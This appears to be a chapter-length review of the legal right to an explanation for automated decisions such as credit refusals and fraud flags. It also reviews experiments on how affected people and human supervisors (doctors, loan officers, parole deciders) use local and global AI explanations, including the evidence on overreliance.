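| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | Effects on the decision | Logic and risks |
| Regulation B | Refusals and other adverse decisions on credit | Specific principal reasons | None |
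| California's rules | Significant ones with little or no human judgment | The logic as applied to the person, on request | Notice before use |
| Canada's directive (2019 version) | Federal administrative ones | On request at level II, automatic at III and IV | Common results, at level I |

### Causes or justifications

Górski argues that lawyers and engineers mean different things by an explanation. Engineers want to know what caused an output. He maintains that the law should give people a *justification*, which sets out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. Judges don't have to describe the brain activity behind their rulings, but a judge who follows an expert's opinion can't just cite the expert's conclusion. Similarly, a bank shouldn't be able to just refer an applicant to a score. He cites the Dutch childcare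 benefits scandal, in which risk scores contributed to discrimination against families, and the officials who relied on the scores could give no reason beyond the computer's output.

In the loan example, the woman can learn from a list of causes that the combination of high debts and a missed payment lost her 6 points, but not why a bank should be allowed to penalise the combination on top of each factor. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate, so the bank ought to be able to justify the extra penalty. Górski also reports that lawyers who saw the output of LIME and similar tools didn't know how to interpret it. He warns of a "regulatory fiction" in which companies comply on paper and consumers learn nothing they can use.

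The risk with his remedy is that a bank could write a persuasive paragraph about responsible lending and high debts when the model had reacted to something else. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" sounded like a fair principle, but it didn't account for the refusal. The words "actually applied" in the ruling guard against this because they tie the explanation to what the system did. An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know its real causes before she can judge whether they justify it, so it seems better to ask for both the causes and the justification.

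A right to an explanation doesn't guarantee an accurate one. None of the laws in the table sets a test for whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its decision, so a bank can choose the method that suits it. This is a serious weakness, but the right is still useful. A false explanation is itself a breach of the GDPR as the court reads it, and an authority can check a written statement against the system. CK's case got as far as it did partly because the company's account of her score didn't match what had happened to her.

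*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, defends the right mainly as a first step towards a complaint. People need to see which factors counted if they suspect discrimination, and the data if they suspect an error. BEUC relies on the Court of Justice's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, under which people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. For the AI Act, it proposes that people first ask for an explanation under Article 86 and then, if the answer points to a breach, complain to the market surveillance authority. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

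BEUC wants these explanations to cover more than the decision, so that a consumer can notice if nobody effectively supervised the system, if its data were biased or if nobody properly validated it. On this reading, the self-employed loan applicant could find out that the vendor never tested the model on people like her. That would be more useful to her than any attribution, but the text of Article 86 hardly supports it. A deployer could fully describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without mentioning the missing test. Article 13 requires information about a system's limits to go to the deployer instead. BEUC therefore asks for official guidelines on Article 86. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on a list of subjects, but the list doesn't include the right to an explanation.

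## What affected people receive and what they make of it

Two lenders can comply with the law and still send a refused applicant very different letters. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her check the facts, find out what she could change, or contest the decision. Many explanations people receive serve only one of these purposes.

### A refusal notice in the United States

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) offers US lenders ten sample forms in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Proper use of the right form satisfies the rule on stating reasons, so lenders have a strong incentive to copy the wording.

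One form is a checklist of 23 possible reasons, with a space for others. For the refused woman, the bank would tick "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". Both reasons are local explanations. She would learn that her debts counted against her, but not that the bank had recorded a debt ratio of 38.

Lenders that use a scoring system can send applicants *Sample Form C-3* (2022). It begins with a global explanation that would fit almost any credit score: the system gives points to items of information based on the repayment histories of many customers. The form then lists four sample reasons, including "Type of occupation". The lender does not have to state which occupation it has on file, so an applicant listed under the wrong one might never notice.

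The form is more useful for finding errors in a credit record. It names the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute anything inaccurate. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else, the woman could find out this way. The form also names the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints, but it doesn't offer her a review of the decision.

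Some letters list both the lender's reasons for the refusal and the main factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. The lender must add the second list if it also bought the score from the agency. The two lists can differ, so an applicant could easily work on the score factors when the lender refused for other reasons.

### SCHUFA's published score

In March 2026, the German credit agency SCHUFA announced a new score with twelve criteria instead of about 100 (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). Each criterion is worth a number of points, and the total ranges from 100 to 999 (Biallo, 2026, *Bis zu 999 Punkte*). People can now see the criteria and work out their score themselves, and Fiedler (2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*) describes several ways to look it up. The scoring rules are a global explanation, and a person's own points are a local one.

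Some people were still confused. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. People reported that their rating fell when the system changed, although their finances had not. One person's rating dropped from "outstanding" to "acceptable", and they could not tell which factors were responsible. The new criteria can explain a person's present score but not the fall, because the earlier rating came from a different and much less transparent formula.

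Others understood the criteria but rejected them. One man objected that moving house could affect his score and asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA says age is not a criterion, but a 22-year-old complained that he lost points for having short contracts and a short credit history, which are normal at his age. These people knew some of the causes of their scores and wanted a justification.

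Correcting the data could also be difficult. One man who wanted to change the recorded age of his address was told that he would need to pay for a registration certificate. He never learned where the recorded date had come from. The vzbv selected especially striking cases, so its report does not show how common such problems are.

Lenders may also use a score other than the published one. In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA has other models, including a separate mortgage score. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) called these scores invisible, while SCHUFA rejected the criticism, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). An applicant could calculate her published score correctly and still be refused because of a score she has never seen. Even if the lender used the published score,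 she would need to know the pass mark.

Many people may never look at the information available to them. Fiedler (2026) reports, citing data from the comparison company Verivox, that consumers rarely request even basic information about their credit rating. They used to have to request their free data by post, so the new app may help. A refusal letter also reaches people who would never have thought to look.

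### An accusation without reasons, and a public register

Claimants of public benefits have sometimes received no explanation. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud, often without staff review. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, on which a US appeals court ruled in 2019, the agency sent them a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, but didn't tell them why it suspected they had. If they failed to answer within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud.

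According to the claimants, some false accusations arose because the system spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and then claimed benefits would appear to have been earning throughout. A notice showing the weekly figures would have let the claimant spot the error at once.

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. A record covers who is responsible for the tool, what it is for, which data it uses, how staff use its output, and how people can appeal. This is global information about the system and the process around it, so a claimant can't learn from it why she was refused. But if, according to the record, an official reviews every case and nobody reviewed hers, she has good reason to complain.

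| What the person receives | Kind of explanation | What she can check | What she can change | What she can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US notice for a scored application | Local reasons and a little global information | Her credit report | The factors named, without knowing by how much | Errors in the report, and discrimination |
| SCHUFA's published score | Both | Her points on each criterion | Some criteria, with a known effect on this score | Wrong data, sometimes at her own expense |
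| Michigan's fraud questionnaire | Neither | Nothing | Nothing | The accusation, without knowing its basis |
| UK register record | Global | Whether the body uses a tool, and how | Nothing in her own case | Departures from the published procedure |

### Legal experts on explanations of loan refusals

The output of explanation software is often no easier to use than these notices. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge this output on behalf of bank customers. They contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and AI, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour. For the questionnaire, the experts acted as a bank's legal consultant.

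The imaginary bank used a forest of decision trees, trained on real German credit data, to reject high-risk applicants. Each expert saw a global SHAP chart, which ranked inputs by average importance, and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the applicant, a table of counterfactuals, or a pair of if-then rules. They judged these explanations for two refusals, one of a high-risk applicant and one of a good customer whom the model had misclassified.

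The experts preferred the local explanations. They found that the global chart did little to explain the decision and was no basis for arguing that someone deserved credit. A small majority thought that counterfactuals, a type of local explanation, would help a customer contest a refusal, but most considered them inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One expert thought they would "make a customer happy" by showing how to improve, but couldn't see how they would reveal discrimination.

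In the interviews, the two experts who compared local and global explanations wanted both, and one suggested giving the global explanation first. State and colleagues also recommend a combination, with plain text alongside any charts and further detail for those who want it. This fits the experts' complaints better than choosing one kind, since several of them couldn't understand the charts of either.

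The experts' answers did not noticeably change when the refusal was mistaken. One expert said the important thing was how the model worked, not the outcome. This result is to be expected, since the charts show how the model decided and not whether it was right. It doesn't prove that experts can't recognise a mistake, because the questions were about the quality of the explanations and only nine people answered.

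### Ratings of a simulated diagnostic system

Older experiments put participants in the position of the affected person. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 students played patients with stomach trouble. A simulated system called MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. After several simulated weeks without lasting improvement, it ordered more tests and changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease.

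One group received a global explanation at the start. It described how MediBot tries the most likely diagnosis first and can therefore be wrong, and gave an example of such an error. A second group received a local explanation every week, with a chart of each disease's probability. The third group received no explanation.

The local explanations raised satisfaction, mainly around the time the diagnosis changed. The global explanation made no difference to satisfaction during the treatment, even though it had warned people about exactly this kind of error. At the end, both groups that received explanations agreed more strongly than the group without them that they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. Alam and Mueller write that the global explanation improved understanding more than the local ones did, but the difference is not significant in their own figures.

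A second experiment, with 113 students, compared only local explanations. Written reasons alone were mostly no better than no explanation. Adding charts or examples of earlier patients helped once the first diagnoses had failed, but by the end all the groups were equally satisfied. The students had reached the correct diagnosis by then, so their situation differed from that of a refused loan applicant. The experiment also relied on the students' ratings of their own understanding and did not test it.

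### Taking one case as the rule

People often *overgeneralise*, taking the reason for one decision as a rule for all of them. Suppose the refused woman reads in her letter that a debt ratio of 28 would have been enough, and she tells her brother. He earns 20 thousand, has a debt ratio of 30 and has missed one payment, so he scores 30. If he cuts his ratio to 28, he will score 32 and fail again.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this and similar mistakes by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. The interviews were about an applicant called Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit and had received a score of 31. The interviewees saw three local explanations of the score, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one input changed. For each explanation, they had to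 name the three most important inputs, say whether a particular input had helped or hurt, predict what would happen if it increased, and suggest how Alex could reach 50. No single explanation answered all four questions.

The interviewees read correctly what each explanation showed. When an explanation didn't answer a question, they rarely noticed and inferred an answer from their own assumptions. Seven thought that the inputs in the counterfactual must be the most important ones. All nine judged importance by the shape of the curves and assumed that the curves would hold for other applicants. Four thought that an attribution showed which way to change an input. One of them reasoned that because three inputs had lowered the score, their values must be too low. That reasoning fails when a high value lowers the score, as it did for the woman with debts.

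Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though the answers were on the screen. Some people stuck with the explanation they found easiest and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered questions with another explanation didn't reliably help either, because its answers never covered why people's first conclusions were unsupported.

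The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and supplies one that can. The researchers tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Some saw only an explanation with a short note on what it conveyed. Others could also ask questions of either the full Navigator or a version that pointed out the explanation's limits without supplying a second one.

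Everyone then took a test on two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four of the ten questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation with a note | Chatbot that only points out limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
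| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who used the chatbots also did better on the answerable questions, which suggests that they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. The short note alone was clearly not enough. Even after using the Navigator, people still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong. They also took the test straight afterwards, so it did not measure how much they would remember a month later, when a real applicant might be preparing an appeal.

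### Explanations that fill each other's gaps

A letter can't hold a conversation, so its author has to anticipate the likely mistakes. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose adding a second explanation that covers what readers are most likely to misread in the first. It should contain something new, repeat little, and still share enough with the first for readers to connect the two. It can also be more or less detailed than the first. The proposal measures what explanation Y adds to explanation X as follows:

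information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the part of that information that Y shares with X. Both are hard to measure, so the formula is more useful as a guide than as a calculation. Suggested stand-ins for H include the length of an explanation and the number of new concepts in it.

In the proposal's example, a feature attribution lists cholesterol as the largest contributor to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual could show that slightly lower blood pressure combined with more exercise would also change the prediction. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think cholesterol hardly matters, so each explanation corrects a mistake the patient might make with the other alone. A counterfactual pairs poorly with a global ranking, because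 readers can't easily connect a change in one case with an average over all cases.

The proposal did not include a user test. In the later interviews, people who saw an attribution and a counterfactual side by side kept their mistaken conclusions, which suggests that a good pair of explanations is not enough. The letter also has to state what the reader can't learn from each explanation.

### Satisfaction, understanding and real appeals

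Studies that only measure how people feel about an explanation can miss such mistakes. In the Navigator experiment, people rated the explanations about equally easy to understand in all conditions, although their ability to recognise unanswerable questions more than doubled. People can even rate the less informative version higher. Those who had learned about an attribution's limits but received no second explanation found it less detailed than those who had seen only the short note.

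People's sense of fairness is just as hard to interpret. In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues compared several styles of explanation for automated decisions and found that the style affected people's sense of justice mainly when the same person saw several styles. An applicant normally gets only one letter, so she has nothing to compare it with. She may find the decision fair because the letter is well written, even if the decision was mistakenly based on someone else's missed payment.

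State and colleagues cite two reviews which found that researchers had tested only about a fifth of the explanation methods they covered on people. Participants in such tests usually judge an invented case that doesn't affect them. The people who complained to the vzbv had real scores and real problems, but nobody knows how many others were satisfied or had given up.

Few studies follow real appeals. A bank could run such a study by randomly sending each refused applicant one of two versions of its refusal letter and recording how many people report an error, how many ask for a review, and how many decisions change. It would also need to check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed, because a reassuring letter might reduce appeals without reducing mistakes.

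### A better notice for the loan applicant

The bank could send the refused woman this notice:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer system gave it a score of 24, and we approve applications that score 40 or more. No member of staff has reviewed the result. The system used three figures, which we ask you to check: your income of 36,000 a year, from your application form; your debt payments of 38% of your income, from your application form and credit record; and one missed payment, from your credit record (the date and the name of the lender are on the next page). The debt payments and the missed payment lowered your score the most, and you lost extra points for having missed a payment while your debt payments were above 35% of your income. If the missed payment is not yours, please tell us, because without it you would have scored 40 and we would have approved the loan. If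 all three figures are right, you would have passed with debt payments of 28% of your income, or with debt payments of 35% and an income of 50,000. We may change the system or the pass mark before you apply again. In general, a higher income raises the score, and debts and missed payments lower it, but how much each one matters differs from person to person, so the figures in this letter may not help anyone else. We have no evidence that the system works for self-employed people. If you are self-employed, please tell us, and a loan officer will decide without using the score. You can ask a loan officer, who can overturn this decision, to review it, and you can send us anything we should know, such as a new work contract. Please write to us at the address below, and we will reply within 14 days.

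The notice leaves out the Shapley values of −11 and −8 because readers tend to treat such numbers as instructions. It gives the woman two possible changes so she doesn't think a debt ratio of 28 is the only way to pass.

None of the US sample forms has a place for a statement like the one about self-employed people. The bank can include it only if the vendor tells the bank about the missing test.

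Before sending the notice to everyone, the bank should test it on a few dozen customers. It could put a wrong figure in some copies and count how many people notice. It could also ask them whether a debt ratio of 28 would be enough for the woman's brother, with "cannot tell from this letter" as one of the answers.

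## Experiments with supervisors

If the refused woman asks for a review, a loan officer has to decide whether to trust the score of 24. Researchers have run many experiments on people in the officer's position, mostly doctors or online volunteers. Some experiments compare local explanations with global ones. Others compare the same advice with and without an explanation, and a bank needs those results before it pays for an explanation tool.

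### What supervisors see

Most displays show the system's advice and add one or more cues. In medical imaging, the cue is often a mark on the picture. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated such displays. Twenty of the studies used Grad-CAM, which colours the areas of an image that most influenced the output. Other systems draw a box around a suspicious area, or show a typical image of the same disease for comparison.

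Displays for decisions based on tables look different. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which the screen listed a loan applicant's details, the AI's suggested decision and a confidence figure from 0 to 100. Below these, some participants saw a bar chart of SHAP values and others saw an if-then rule (an anchor). In the chart for the refused woman, the longest bar would be for debt.

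A display can also combine several cues. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, built one for finding lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans. It marked each nodule on the scan, used orange for those it classified as malignant, and showed its confidence as a percentage and an icon. Half of the 20 radiologists in the experiment also saw each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location, to explain the classification. The icon for high confidence in a malignant finding stood for a 38% probability that the nodule was malignant. A radiologist who looked only at the icon could easily have assumed a much higher probability.

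Supervisors can get an overview of the model before they start work. In one experiment, all 20 radiologists first took a tutorial on what the system could do and where it tended to fail, with examples of obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. Their average score on an 11-question test about the system rose from 5.7 to 8.6. It did not rise significantly further after they read seven scans with the system's help. Seven scans is not many, but the result suggests that supervisors should be taught a system's limits rather than left to discover them by using it.

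### Chest X-rays with a box or a typical example

The most detailed comparison of local and global explanations is an online experiment that US researchers ran in 2022 and published in 2024. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of the 220 were still in specialist training. For each of eight chest X-rays, the doctors looked at the patient's history and the image, then received advice from "ChestAId", supposedly an AI tool about as good as an expert. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice, which was right in six of each doctor's cases and wrong in two. The doctors could accept, edit or reject it.

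One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the areas of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the AI's advice. The other group saw what the researchers called global explanations. These showed the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time on the advice | Quick acceptance |
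|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Local | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds | 1.37 higher than global |
| Right | Global | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds | Baseline |
| Wrong | Local | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds | 1.32 higher than global |
| Wrong | Global | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds | Baseline |

When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 7.5 percentage points more often than the other group. When it was wrong, they were correct 2.5 points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups got about three quarters of those diagnoses wrong, so neither explanation gave much protection against wrong advice. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

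The researchers measured quick acceptance by dividing the agreement between a doctor's final diagnosis and the advice by the seconds spent on it. Full agreement after 20 seconds would score about 5, and after 10 seconds about 10. They interpreted a high score as reliance without verification, and found that boxes raised the score whether the advice was right or wrong. But a box is quicker to take in than a second X-ray, which would raise the score even if doctors checked the advice just as carefully. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that boxes made doctors careless.

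A box can help or mislead doctors, depending on the X-ray. When the advice correctly identified a rib fracture, 64% of doctors with a box made the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with a typical example. A rib fracture is easy to overlook, and an example from another patient doesn't show where to look. When the advice wrongly reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, only 6 of 28 doctors with a box made the right diagnosis, compared with 11 of 28 with an example. The box may have persuaded some of them to see something in a healthy lung. These groups are small, though, and wrong advice about the rib fracture did less harm with a box than with an example.

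The benefit of boxes also depended on the stated confidence, which varied at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes only if the confidence was low, and the other doctors only if it was high. The doctors' ratings of the tool's usefulness did not differ reliably between the two explanations, so a hospital that chose a display by asking its staff could have missed a difference of 7.5 points.

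### Whether the level made the difference

The typical example was hardly a global explanation, because it depended on the diagnosis suggested for this patient, and the note was about this patient's X-ray. It resembles showing similar past cases, which explains a single decision. The experiment therefore shows that a box can work better than an example, but it provides much less evidence about local and global explanations in general.

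Cau and Spano's data have a similar problem. They combined data from 146 people who decided on loans and 96 who screened job applicants, all recruited online, and compared bar charts with what they call model-centric explanations. In the loan task, these were anchors, which are local. In the hiring task, they were general rules or descriptions of the model's behaviour, which are global, so only this task compared local and global explanations.

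When the AI was right, its stated confidence affected the odds of a correct decision more than the kind of explanation did. Those odds were 2.83 times as high with high stated confidence as with low, and 1.46 times as high with a bar chart as with a model-centric explanation.

Cau and Spano also looked at *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and stated low confidence, bar charts reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking and increased it among people who do. Perhaps people who like to think are better at finding reasons why the AI could be right. But the result is based on 133 decisions and is only just significant. The percentages are also inconsistent, because the paper reports that bar charts cut overreliance from 28% to 11% in the first group, while its regression implies a fall from about 81% to 62% in the hiring task. This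 evidence is too weak to justify designing displays for different personalities.

The value of a global explanation may also depend on the task. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) propose that global explanations help people who make predictions from tables, such as whether someone will reoffend, because the connection between the data and the outcome is hard to see. They propose that global explanations help less with text, which people can read and judge for themselves. This is plausible, and it would make global explanations useful to loan officers. However, the proposal rests on four studies. Two of them found no benefit, and the survey's table lists one of those two as using tabular data.

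*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) identifies two medical studies that compared local and global explanations. Both favoured local explanations, but one appears to be the chest X-ray experiment. The present evidence is thin, but local explanations seem better for judging one case at a time. Global explanations may be more useful in training, where the lung tutorial clearly improved radiologists' understanding of the system.

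### Advice with explanations and advice alone

Far more experiments have tested whether explanations add anything to the advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 of them, from 27 articles. In all 33, people chose between set answers, and the researchers knew which was correct.

Haag measured the effects in standard deviations, which makes experiments with different tasks comparable. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), based on about 4,589 participants. Compared with advice alone, it improved performance by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 participants. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 12 percentage points, the first effect would be about 6 more correct decisions per 100 and the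 second about 1. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice rather than the explanations, although one figure shouldn't be subtracted from the other because the two comparisons come from partly different experiments.

Even the one extra correct decision is doubtful. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, for example by checking whether the researchers had documented how they assigned people to groups and whether they had removed participants afterwards. The weaker the experiment, the larger the benefit it reported for explanations:

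| Experiments that compared explained advice with advice alone | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 |
| Examples | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 |

Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. A bank that read only the most encouraging studies would expect several times the improvement that the most rigorous studies found.

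The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Feature attributions did slightly better than examples and counterfactuals, but the difference could be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. An applicant can learn from a counterfactual what would have got her the loan, for instance, but the officer has to decide whether the present score is right. The suggestion is sensible but untested, because the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

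The small average doesn't seem to result mainly from large gains in some experiments cancelling out large losses in others. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average hardly changed (0.10) and most of the variation between experiments disappeared. Gains and losses can still cancel out within an experiment if explanations make people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice.

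The meta-analysis covers only accuracy, so an explanation that just saved an officer five minutes per file, or gave her something to tell the applicant, would not have counted as an improvement. In some experiments, the group without explanations saw a confidence figure with the AI's advice, which may have made the advice more useful than it would be in a system that gives only a decision.

### What doctors gain

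Two reviews published in 2026 give rather different counts of results in medicine. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies of how explanations affected doctors' performance with AI advice. Five reported gains, six no effect and two harm. One of the five appears to be the chest X-ray experiment, which had no group without explanations and so isn't evidence that explanations work better than advice alone. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. But in two others, explanations had the effect they should, and doctors trusted the AI less after it explained a wrong answer.

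Ud Din and colleagues report better results for medical imaging. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 found a positive effect. However, some of these studies compared explained advice with no AI at all. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI advice, and 88.5% with advice and a heatmap. The heatmap accounts for only 0.8 points of the 6-point improvement over working alone, and that 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant. The studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

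Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made doctors safer, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where it had been set up to give a wrong classification. In the other, which involved 28 clinicians and breast cancer diagnosis, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less accurate. Both designs that helped were built to counter overreliance. One made it harder to accept the AI's advice without thinking, and the other presented contrasting explanations.

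Explanations can also lower trust for the wrong reason. In the lung experiment by Ewals and colleagues, radiologists who saw the features of each nodule trusted the system less by the end, while the others' trust did not change significantly. Some who saw the features asked why nodules with the same features received different estimates of malignancy. The participants didn't know that two expert radiologists had written the features by hand, so they were comparing the model's estimates with an explanation unrelated to how the model worked.

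The drop in trust did not noticeably change their decisions. The 20 radiologists recommended the right follow-up in 94 of 140 assessments before they saw the system's advice and in 100 afterward. Those who saw the nodule features changed their assessments about as often as those who didn't.

### Learning whether the advice was right

A supervisor who never learns how a case turned out has little chance of learning when to trust an explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* by recoding 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten gave participants the correct answer after each case.

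Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people using AI with that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This standard is harder to meet than Haag's. Suppose loan officers get 70% of decisions right, the AI gets 80% right, and officers with the AI get 77% right. The AI has helped the officers, but the result counts as negative because the AI does better alone.

By this standard, people who had explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). People who had both explanations and feedback tended to do better, by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no apparent difference.

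These results don't prove that feedback makes explanations work. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, and the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Still, a supervisor could plausibly learn more from explanations and feedback together than from either alone. For example, explanations could show a loan officer that the model had penalised applicants for debts they were about to pay off. If she also found out how those loans ended, she might notice that the model is usually wrong in such cases.

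Loan officers get this feedback slowly, because a borrower may default years after the decision. A bank could train officers on old loans, showing them the score and explanation first and the outcome afterwards. The officers would learn only about the kinds of applicants the bank had accepted, but most experiments have given participants less feedback than that.

### Why explanations miss wrong advice

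Guo and colleagues showed that an ideal reasoner with the whole file would learn nothing from an explanation. But officers have limited time and attention, so an explanation can change how they work, for better or worse.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people may skip the explanation, and even the prediction, when a case looks clear-cut. People with nothing at stake may skip the explanation in difficult cases too. Of the studies in the survey that found overreliance, five had recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no overreliance had tested professionals on realistic tasks. Online experiments may therefore exaggerate overreliance, although professionals can overrely too, as did the clinicians who accepted 86% of misclassifications.

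Other people take any explanation, whatever its content, as a sign that the system is competent, and so they trust it more. This would explain why random highlighting helped almost as much as LIME in the experiment on fake hotel reviews. The added trust helps when the system's advice is good, but it also leads people to accept mistakes they might otherwise have questioned.

Explanations are useful because they can make an AI's output easier to check. The box on the X-ray let a doctor look at one spot and see whether the rib was broken. A bar chart can similarly show a loan officer which figure to check first.

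An explanation can make scores quicker to check and still lead a supervisor to check less, because it can also raise her trust in them. Suppose an officer thinks that 1 score in 20 is wrong, and that catching a wrong score is worth an hour of her time. Checking a score is then worth 3 minutes on average. Searching the whole file takes 10 minutes, so she doesn't check. A bar chart that points her to the debts cuts this to 2 minutes, so she does. But if the chart also leads her to think that only 1 score in 50 is wrong, a check is worth just 1.2 minutes, and she stops checking.

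Knowing the model's limits helps the officer choose which cases to check, though it doesn't make any single check quicker. If she knows that nobody tested the model on self-employed people, she may put the chance of a wrong score at 1 in 4 for such an applicant. It is then worth spending 15 minutes on a check, which is enough time to read the whole file.

Whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision may also matter. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on an AI if they see its recommendation before they form their own view, so one remedy is to make them decide first. Jackson and colleagues, however, describe a study in which clinicians performed better when the advice came first. These findings can both be true, because if the AI is much more accurate than the person, relying on it more will raise average accuracy even though more of its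 mistakes go uncorrected. A hospital that adds a human check mainly to catch those mistakes should still prefer that the doctor decide first.

### A chart of the AI's bias in parole decisions

An explanation designed for one kind of error might work better than a general one. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 people without special expertise in the United States, half Black and half white. The participants decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates, whose criminal histories came from real records. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group overall and how much each input contributed to the bias, so it was a global explanation.

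The recommendations were right half the time for every group, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers, so neither gave participants any useful information about a candidate. If the charts helped, it must have been by making people think harder about their own decisions.

Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. But when participants refused parole, they were right more often with the charts (63%) than with recommendations alone (53%) or no help (45%). The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates also shrank, from 27 percentage points without help to 17 with recommendations and 11 with charts. The gap between men and women shrank similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer than they were without help.

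The different numbers of cases make this conclusion doubtful. Someone who judges both ethnic groups equally well and gets 60% right would, by luck alone, show an average gap of about 27 points between the groups after seeing four candidates from each, 19 points after eight, and 14 after sixteen. These figures are close to what the experiment found. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the difference in case numbers was not a significant problem, but that difference could account for the whole improvement in fairness.

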